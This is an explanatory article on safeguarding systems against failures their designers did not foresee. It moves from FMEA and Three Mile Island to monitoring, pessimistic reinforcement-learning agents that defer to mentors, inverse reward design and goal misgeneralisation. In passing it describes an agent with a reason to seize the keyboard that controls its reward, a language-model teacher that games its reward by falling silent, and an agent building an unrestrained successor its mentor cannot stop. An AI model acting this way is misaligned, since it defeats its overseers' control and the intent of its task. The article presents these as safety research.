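# Defending against failure modes that designers never anticipated

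## Why some failures cannot be listed in advance, and four ways to prepare for them

A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, such as a valve sticking open, a nurse skipping a dose, or a program misreading a date. Designers usually protect a system by listing its failure modes and giving each serious one a safeguard or a test. An unanticipated failure is one the designers did not think of, so they have built nothing specific against it, but they can still use general strategies. A system can act cautiously where it has little information, stop or ask for help when it is uncertain, watch for departures from normal operation, or have several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

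Nuclear engineers, hospitals and oil companies worked on this problem before machine learning became common, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Machine learning makes the problem harder because engineers have no written rules to check line by line. A trained model's behaviour comes from numerical weights that an optimisation procedure has adjusted.

### How engineers list failure modes

The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. Analysts divide a system into parts, down to an agreed level of detail, and work out how each part could fail and how the failure would affect the part and the whole system. Hospitals apply it to processes of care. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. A team from several professions picks a high-risk process, draws it as a flowchart and lists the possible failures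 at each step, with their causes and effects. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number". It addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

Multiplying the scores is unreliable because they are ranks, not quantities. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability comes to 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity of each by one point changes the totals to 256 and 216. But an unlisted failure is a bigger problem than a badly scored one, because it gets no score at all.

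Shebl and colleagues compared two teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports from the same English teaching hospitals. The teams had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type on the lists. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, found that the centre's analysis had failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. The proportions are rough because the samples are small and staff do not report every incident, but the studies show that competent teams miss ordinary failures as well as strange ones.

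Attendance is part of the explanation, since only 14 of the 70 people the hospitals had invited took part. Another part is the scope of the analysis. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) called for all probable failures "within specified ground rules", and those rules excluded software. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), includes software and human action but still limits what an analysis covers.

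Even with better attendance and wider scope, a team could not examine every combination of failures. A system with 100 listed failure modes has 4,950 possible pairs of them and 161,700 possible triples, too many to work through by hand. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) gives the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 as an example. A blowout was an obvious event to include in any risk analysis of an oil well, but the combination of failures was a surprise. The crew misjudged a pressure test and missed signs in the log data that fluid was entering the well, the diverter could not carry off the gas, and the blowout preventer's cutting valve did not seal the well. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that tracing each failure back to a root cause leaves out feedback loops and diffuse influences such as commercial pressure.

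For systems that work in the open world, the list of possible situations also has no natural end. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with stop signs. A self-driving car must obey a tilted or half-hidden sign but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. An engineer can add each of these cases to a list only after someone has thought of it.

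### Three grades of surprise

What could have prevented an unforeseen failure depends partly on how unforeseen it was. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events the analysts knew about but judged too improbable to matter. For software and AI, the last category needs a slight change, because often people have discussed the failure but nobody has judged its probability or measured how often it happens.

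The purest kind of unanticipated failure is one that nobody had conceived of, and it is probably the rarest kind in a mature industry. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives a new type of virus as an example, and considers such events less likely where people have strong knowledge and long experience. Only general strategies can help against failures of this kind.

Failures called "unforeseen" were often already known elsewhere but not considered in the particular design. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water until its core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that such valves had stuck open nine times before at plants built by the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. Preventing this kind of failure is mostly a matter of collecting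 incident reports and passing them on.

Before the same accident, people had also discussed the danger without testing it. More than a year earlier, after a milder incident at the Davis-Besse plant, an engineer at the manufacturer had written that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. But nobody had programmed the operators' training simulator to reproduce the conditions they later faced. Running the test is the obvious remedy, although a test can mislead. Until about 1960, according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and the experiments that supported this belief had used too little gas.

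Strictly speaking, a failure that people have discussed is a borderline case of an "unanticipated" failure. For practical purposes it belongs with the others, because the system has no specific defence against it when it happens.

### Four general strategies

Conservatism means choosing actions that remain acceptable under the worst plausible assumption about what is unknown. A driver who slows before a blind bend, enough to stop within the visible stretch of road, doesn't need to guess whether a fallen tree or a cow lies beyond it. The strategy works only if at least one action is safe under every possibility considered, and the truth is among those possibilities. Designers therefore need to consider enough possibilities to include the real danger, but not so many that the system does nothing useful.

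With uncertainty-triggered shutdown, a system stops, hands over or asks for help once its uncertainty passes a threshold. This requires an uncertainty estimate that rises when the system is likely to be wrong. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues explain this property, called calibration, with a weather forecast. When a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of such occasions. They reported in 2021 that models were often overconfident, and that calibration was harder still on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different statistical source than the training data. Unforeseen failures often begin with such inputs. The system also needs a safe fallback behaviour for when it stops normal operation, and what is safe depends on the situation, since braking works well in a car park but poorly on a level crossing.

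Anomaly detection flags inputs, internal states or behaviour that differ from a record of normal operation, so designers can use it without describing the failure in advance. The record must be wide enough to cover the legitimate variety of the system's work. The failure must also show up in something the designers measure, and some failures may not, because they look normal. Finally, someone or something must be ready to respond to the flag.

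Defence in depth uses several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an anomaly detector can be one of these layers and can also trigger a fallback, so in practice designers mix the strategies. The layers need to fail for different reasons. In a common-cause failure, one weakness or event defeats several safeguards at once, which can leave the whole set no more protective than a single layer. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the overall miss rate only if the layers fail independently.

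### Responding to the cause or to the effect

Safeguards also differ in what triggers them. A cause-keyed safeguard responds to a particular initiating event, so someone must have anticipated that event. An effect-keyed safeguard responds to a dangerous condition, whatever caused it. For example, a household circuit breaker cuts off the current when it exceeds a limit, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a nail through a cable.

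Three Mile Island had both sorts, and the accident shows how they can interfere with each other. On 28 March 1979 the relief valve opened as designed but failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours. The high pressure injection system, which pumps water into the reactor, had come on automatically, without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that this system would have prevented the core damage despite the stuck valve if the operators had left it alone. Instead, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to hold a specified water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system, and they feared that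 the cooling system was filling up.

The physical barriers around the core, which also work without anyone diagnosing the fault, did better. About 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's primary cooling loop alone.

The emergency procedures of the time made the operators' position worse. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong steps, and there were no steps at all for an accident that the procedure writers had not imagined. After the accident, the industry rewrote many procedures around symptoms, a change that *Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures* calls revolutionary. Operators now watch a small number of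 critical safety functions, such as core cooling, and can act to restore a failing one before they know why it is failing.

Symptoms can also mislead operators. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, raises the concern that different accidents can produce similar symptoms and so lead operators to an ineffective response. The operators in 1979 had responded to a symptom, the pressuriser level, that was a poor guide to the state of the core. A safeguard triggered by an effect can cover causes that nobody listed, but its designers still have to choose the right effect to measure. It also tends to act later, since the effect must appear first.

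### Misses, false alarms and warning time

Three quantities describe how well a safeguard detects failures. The miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Warning time is the interval between the flag and the last moment when someone could still prevent the harm. Even a correct alarm cannot help prevent the harm if it leaves no warning time. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind events.

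An anomaly detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so the threshold determines both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) explains why the false alarm rate is easier to control. To hold false alarms at 1%, an engineer takes the scores of known normal cases and sets the threshold so that 99% of them fall below it. To hold misses at 1%, the engineer would need the scores of failures, but there are no labelled examples of unknown kinds of failure.

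Dietterich and his collaborators found a partial way round. Suppose that unlabelled data from live operation contain a share α of novel cases. Write F₀ for the cumulative distribution of scores among normal cases and Fₘ for the distribution in the live mixture. The distribution among novel cases is then

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α,

and the engineer can read a threshold from it. The method needs an estimate of α, and the amount of data it needs grows roughly as 1/α². If novel cases become ten times rarer, the engineer needs about a hundred times as much data. That is workable for novelties that turn up regularly and hopeless for a failure that has never yet occurred.

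When failures are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false, even if its detection and false-alarm rates are known and look good. Suppose a system fails once in every 100,000 actions, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of normal actions. In ten million actions, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 99,999 false alarms on the 9,999,900 normal actions. Only 90 of its 100,089 alarms are real, or about one in 1,100.

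Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about one in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 112. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 111,000 normal actions. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm at the original rates, finding each real failure takes about eighteen and a half hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. People then stop checking carefully, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues give this alarm fatigue as the reason for wanting few false alarms as well as few misses. Having the alarm stop the system automatically would avoid the fatigue, but it would also halt one normal action in a hundred.

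### Testing a defence against something nobody has thought of

Designers cannot write a test for a failure they have not imagined, so every test of these strategies uses a substitute. One option is for researchers to build and tune a defence without showing it certain types of failure, then test it on those held-out types. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar approach for deliberate attacks, testing defences against attacks whose specifications the defenders do not know beforehand. But whoever chose the held-out types had already thought of them, and they may resemble familiar failures more than a real surprise would. They also become less useful once the defenders have seen the results, because the defenders then build the next version knowing about those failures.

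Past incidents avoid the first of these problems, since no experimenter invented them. Shebl and colleagues used them to test the hospital lists. But an incident log contains only what someone noticed and reported, which biases it towards visible failures, and an investigator who knows the outcome can easily overrate a safeguard that would have worked only with precise settings. Records also seldom show how many false alarms the same safeguard would have raised when nothing was wrong.

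Real cases are still the best evidence available, provided that the same four questions can be answered for each one. Did a safeguard detect the failure, or did a person happen to notice it? When was it detected, relative to the harm? Who or what acted on the warning? What burden did the safeguard impose, including when nothing was wrong?

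## An agent that assumes the worst about situations it has not seen

A conservative system needs a rule for deciding which possibilities to guard against. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn to choose actions that earn more numerical reward. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers could not have described that event. The agent is a mathematical idealisation that nobody can run except in very simple settings, but the proof is still useful because it shows what this sort of protection depends on and what its drawbacks are.

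### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models. A world-model is a program that takes the whole history and a proposed action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each model has a prior weight, the probability that the agent assigns to it before seeing any data. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This update is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are called posterior weights.

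The models use the whole history because a complex environment rarely repeats exactly, and the agent has to judge which past experience applies to its current situation. In a small, repetitive world, an agent could stay safe by doing only what it had seen a mentor do in the same state.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the agent's pessimism. The agent ranks its models from most to least probable and adds them to a set, one at a time, until their combined weight exceeds β. It then considers every possible policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions. For each one it calculates the expected reward under each model in the set, counting later rewards for less and scaling the total to lie between 0 and 1. The lowest of these figures is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent prefers the policy for which it is highest. In symbols, if V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world-model ν and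 Mᵝ is the set of models, the agent chooses π to maximise

min { V(π, ν) : ν in Mᵝ }.

An agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would never learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave their agent a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a second collection of weighted models that predict what the mentor would do. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero, because then every policy looks worthless under at least one model in the set. The designers have to keep the real rewards above a small positive minimum, so that a zero appears only in the agent's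 predictions.

### Three models and two thresholds

To see what β does, suppose the agent has three world-models and can choose between a new action and the action its mentor usually takes.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the new action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value of the mentor's action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximised its expected reward would take the new action, which is worth 0.882 on average against 0.6. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 would also take it. Model A's weight is below 0.95, but A and B together reach 0.98, so the agent considers only those two models, and the new action is worth 0.9 in the worse of them.

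With β at 0.99, the combined weight of models A and B, 0.98, is too low, so the set must also include model C. The new action is now worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent takes the mentor's action instead. The evidence is the same, but the agent now considers a model with only 2% of the weight. It would make the same choice however good the new action looked under models A and B.

The agent doesn't need to defer here, since it can take the mentor's usual action by itself. It would defer if model C gave that action a value of zero too, as might happen when the whole situation is unfamiliar. The mentor can also make the new action available by trying it. If a positive reward follows, that rules out model C, which predicted no reward. If A and B predicted the outcome equally well, their weights become about 0.92 and 0.08, and the agent will take the new action even with β at 0.99.

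### Why nobody has to name the event

In the safety theorem, an "event" is any condition that a program could check by reading the history up to and including the latest action. The designers choose limits on computing time and memory, and the agent's collection contains every world-model within those limits. For an event E that a program can check within slightly tighter limits, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

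1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof relies on a double of the true model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Because a program can check for E within the limits, the double is within the limits too, so it is already in the collection. Until E happens, Bayes' rule keeps the two models' weights in the same ratio, the constant c, however much experience the agent gathers. If β is high enough to bring the double into the set, any policy that causes E at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers.

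The designers never write E down, because the collection holds a double for every event within the limits, including harmless ones. In a forum post of the same title, michaelcohen (2020), the paper's first author, explained that designers need to know only an upper bound on how hard the bad outcome is to compute. They also have to set β high enough. More complicated events require a higher β because their doubles start with less weight.

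The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the double has a thousandth of that. To hold the chance of causing E to 1%, the designers must set β to 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period would help, because the true model gains weight in the meantime. If its weight reached 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to bound the probability that an action causes harm. With high probability, the true theory remains among the plausible ones, so the actual risk is no higher than the highest risk under any plausible theory. This method requires a definition of harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent does not need.

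Cohen and Hutter's other main result is that if the true world-model and the mentor's real policy are both in the agent's collections, then with probability 1 the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's to within any margin, however small, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both values are measured from whatever situation the agent has reached. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns twice as much reward as tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever its β.

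### What the proof needs, and what caution costs

Both results assume that the true world-model is in the collection. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every model that a computer could in principle simulate, but then the posterior weights are impossible to compute in practice. A smaller collection is easier to work with but protects against fewer events, since it lacks many of the doubles. The designers no longer have to list failure modes one by one, but they still have to decide which kinds of program to include.

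The guarantee also covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E next year" is also an event, but michaelcohen notes that it may be harder to compute than E and so may fall outside the limits.

The mentor must be safe, because the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E. Still, Cohen and Hutter require less of the mentor than other schemes require of a person who watches an agent and blocks dangerous moves. The mentor has to avoid causing disaster itself, but doesn't need to recognise when someone else's sequence of actions is dangerous.

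The most serious objection is that conservatism leads to inaction. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, commented under michaelcohen's post that an agent with β high enough to be safe might always defer, and so be useless. In the post, michaelcohen concedes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that its usefulness at a safe β is unclear. Earlier experiments give this worry some support. Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett (2003) found extreme pessimism, in which an agent maximises its worst possible return, to be more harmful than helpful.

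The performance theorem only partly answers this objection. It shows that the probability of deferring goes to zero at any β below 1, but not how quickly, so an agent could defer at nearly every step for a thousand years and still satisfy the theorem.

Cohen and Hutter offer two informal replies. People often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, so an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit those patterns and outperform a human mentor. Moderate pessimism may also be enough to prevent some serious failures. Suppose an agent thinks its rewards might depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An ordinary reward maximiser has a reason to seize the keyboard and find out which. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would leave it alone, because seizing it would displease the operators. These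 replies are plausible, but they don't identify a β that is both safe and useful.

### Staying close to human behaviour is not enough

A more familiar way to restrain an agent is to keep it close to human behaviour. Developers often do this when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They start from a base model that has learned to predict human text, and penalise the new model for departing from it. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new model's outputs give that they did not come from the base model.

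In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed why this restraint can fail in new situations. A careful predictor of human behaviour is uncertain what a person would do in circumstances it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, especially simple ones. A reward-seeking agent can then take those actions at a small penalty. They proved that after an unprecedented event, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward is available for a total penalty that depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. The penalty is therefore small when both are simple.

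More training data barely helps. It raises the penalty only because, as simple events occur in the data, the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. The complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To see whether anything similar happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained agents on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the agent's KL budget, but staying silent used very little. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated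 the base model's teaching above this agent's in 88.7% of cases, and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

The experiment supports one part of the argument, that it takes little effort for an agent to steer a predictor of human text into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It did not test the full theorem, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is far less serious than a catastrophe.

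The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest figures are 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, an action that the human would never take gets a probability of zero, and any finite limit on KL divergence from the imitator rules it out. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Its requests for help become rare enough that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

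Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail to include the same plausible explanation (a common-cause failure).

### Asking for help without a model of the world

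*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian world-models because of the computation they require. In each round, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, so the agent's overall chance of surviving is the product of its chances in each round. A 1% risk per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds and its own.

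The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find the safe action in another. An agent that seldom asks leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

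The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods, and if an action the mentor takes for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Their algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, updates it by asking the mentor at random intervals, and normally follows a policy drawn from the list. Before taking an action, it checks how far the current input is from the nearest one for which the mentor chose that action, and if the distance is too great, it asks the mentor instead. The learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

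Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of rounds with a request go to zero as the number of rounds grows. How quickly they do so depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests is at most about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds and one dimension, these limits are 0.01 for the regret and 100,000 requests. With ten dimensions, they are about 0.5 and 720,000 requests, more than a human helper could handle. An actual agent might do much better than these upper limits, but they guarantee little for inputs as rich as camera images.

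Local generalisation also assumes that inputs closely resembling familiar ones do not call for a different action. If one does, the distance check will not trigger a request, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as the measure of similarity.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proving a similar result for agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. Their agent has to earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster, and both its average shortfall and its rate of requests for help go to zero.

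If no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analysed an agent that starts with a good policy for familiar inputs and can abstain on unfamiliar ones. Abstaining suits only tasks in which doing nothing is safe.

### Recent attempts to bring the idea closer to practice

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the 2020 agent's set of models with a simpler device. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very bad reward, −L, that the designers never give. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can predict falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% probability of permanent disaster is enough for a mentor to take over, even if everything would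 otherwise go perfectly. Mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

This version comes with rates, which the 2020 agent lacked. Over T steps, the number at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and so becomes a vanishing share of the total. The expected number of safety overrides is at most

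L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

This formula quantifies the objection about inaction. The agent will never be the first to trigger an event if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles both the L required and the upper bound on overrides. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^(−100), the bound is about 6.9 million steps. Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe would raise it to about 7 billion. The actual number of overrides may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

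Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve a result that none of its mentors could. A mentor who takes over must deal with the situation earlier decisions created, and may not know a safe way out. If the agent has already built a successor without the same restraint, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

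Any working version would have to replace the ideal predictor with a trained one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyzes how this affects the decision to defer, for agents with a fixed time horizon. The trained agent is certain to make the same decision as the ideal one only when the ideal value differs from the threshold by a margin of (L + 1)b + ζ, where b bounds the prediction error and ζ bounds the planning error. Raising the threshold by (L + 1)b ensures that the trained agent defers whenever the ideal one would, but it also leads to some unnecessary requests. A large L makes the ideal agent safer but magnifies the trained agent's errors.

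The ideal agent and the trained agent can agree about when to defer without being equally safe. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments, where the action that succeeds in one fails in the other. The ideal agent rates the two actions equally and breaks the tie with a fixed rule. A tiny prediction error is enough to make the trained agent choose the other action. Neither agent defers, but in one of the environments the ideal agent always succeeds and the trained agent always fails.

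Unfamiliar situations are the hardest for a trained predictor, because its average error can be small even when its error in a rare case is large. If a situation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in training, the limit on prediction error after it arises is 10,000 times looser than the limit for training as a whole, and Suwandi proves that this factor is unavoidable. No limit applies to situations that could not have arisen in training.

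## Two game experiments in which the designer left something out

The theorems about pessimistic agents rely on an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Researchers have also tested simpler kinds of caution on agents they could run, in small games where the designer had overlooked something. In a grid world, the designer wrote a reward that ignored lava, but a cautious agent often avoided the lava anyway. In a platform game called CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the coin was always in the same place in the training levels. The agent learned to go to that place whether or not the coin was there. When researchers let it ask for help, it mostly asked after it had gone wrong.

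### A reward written for a world without lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to cross open ground to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards the robot for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot is then used somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

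They have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. She chose it because it led to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. Other rewards, including some with a heavy penalty for lava, would have led to the same behaviour there, and any of them could be what she meant. The robot therefore has to know both the reward Alice wrote and the world she was designing for.

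To make this precise, describe a route by a list of numbers φ, called features, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses. The reward for a route is w·φ, where w is a list of weights, one for each feature. Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write w̃ the better those routes are by her true standard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that w is the true list of weights is then

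P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) × P(w) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's prior belief, and β is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward Alice might have written, which stops the robot from favouring weights that would score any behaviour highly.

The training world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero, so the weight doesn't affect the result. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava at all. The robot learns much more about grass, because the training world has grass and Alice's reward steers the robot around it.

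Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because it means solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of possible rewards. The second uses a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from demonstrations. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in the training world under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

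### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Being uncertain about lava does not make the robot avoid it. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each square of dirt subtracts 1. A direct route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The robot draws three lists of weights from its posterior. The weight for dirt is −1 in all three, but the weight for lava is +5 in the first, 0 in the second and −10 in the third.

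The detour is worth 11 points under all three. The direct route is worth 27, 17 or −3, an average of about 13.7, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would drive through the lava. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, −3 and 11, and takes the detour. Cohen and Hutter later applied the same principle to whole models of the world, but here only the reward is uncertain.

The robot can look for the worst case once per route or separately at every step. In the step-by-step version, it chooses the route that maximises

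Σₜ min { w·φ(sₜ) : w in the sample },

where sₜ is the square it occupies at step t. This is more cautious, because a different list of weights can supply the worst case at each step. It also worked much better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. With one worst case per route, a single list has to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once, and the sample may not contain such a list.

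The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. If the features are shifted so that one of two actions scores zero under every list of weights, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless the other is better under all of them. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so the designers have to choose a reference. If they use the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from the training world worked best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps usually offered a route similar to those in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to vary by case.

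### Four versions of the lava world

In four versions of the task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots that used inverse reward design with robots that followed the written reward literally. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, although the training maps contained no lava. In another, it had two sensors whose terrain readings always matched in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot took into account that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified. It reliably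 avoided the lava in both versions.

The other versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. In one version, the reward came from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, so its value for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the easier versions, because many formulas that fitted the examples equally well gave lava a low value.

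In the remaining version, a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target before the robot calculated its reward. All the robots did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, which attracted the literal robot. The cautious robot also had more trouble working out what it was uncertain about, because the classifier had transformed the original measurements.

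The experiment shows that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, without a rule about that danger. It provides less evidence about the drawbacks of this caution, because lava was the only new terrain in the test maps, so avoiding everything new was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The designer was simulated, and in the two versions with terrain features, the researchers drew the written reward at random. Real designers may make more systematic mistakes.

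The method also requires the true reward to be close to one that the robot can consider, which here meant a weighted sum of features. If the robot had recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum would have matched what Alice wanted, and the method could not be expected to work well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxed this condition, requiring only a prior over possible rewards and a workable way to approximate the posterior. Designers still have to supply a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

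### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over walls and gaps and avoid monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin is normally at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when the coin is placed somewhere else, an agent trained this way gets past the obstacles as skilfully as before but ignores the coin and runs to the right-hand wall.

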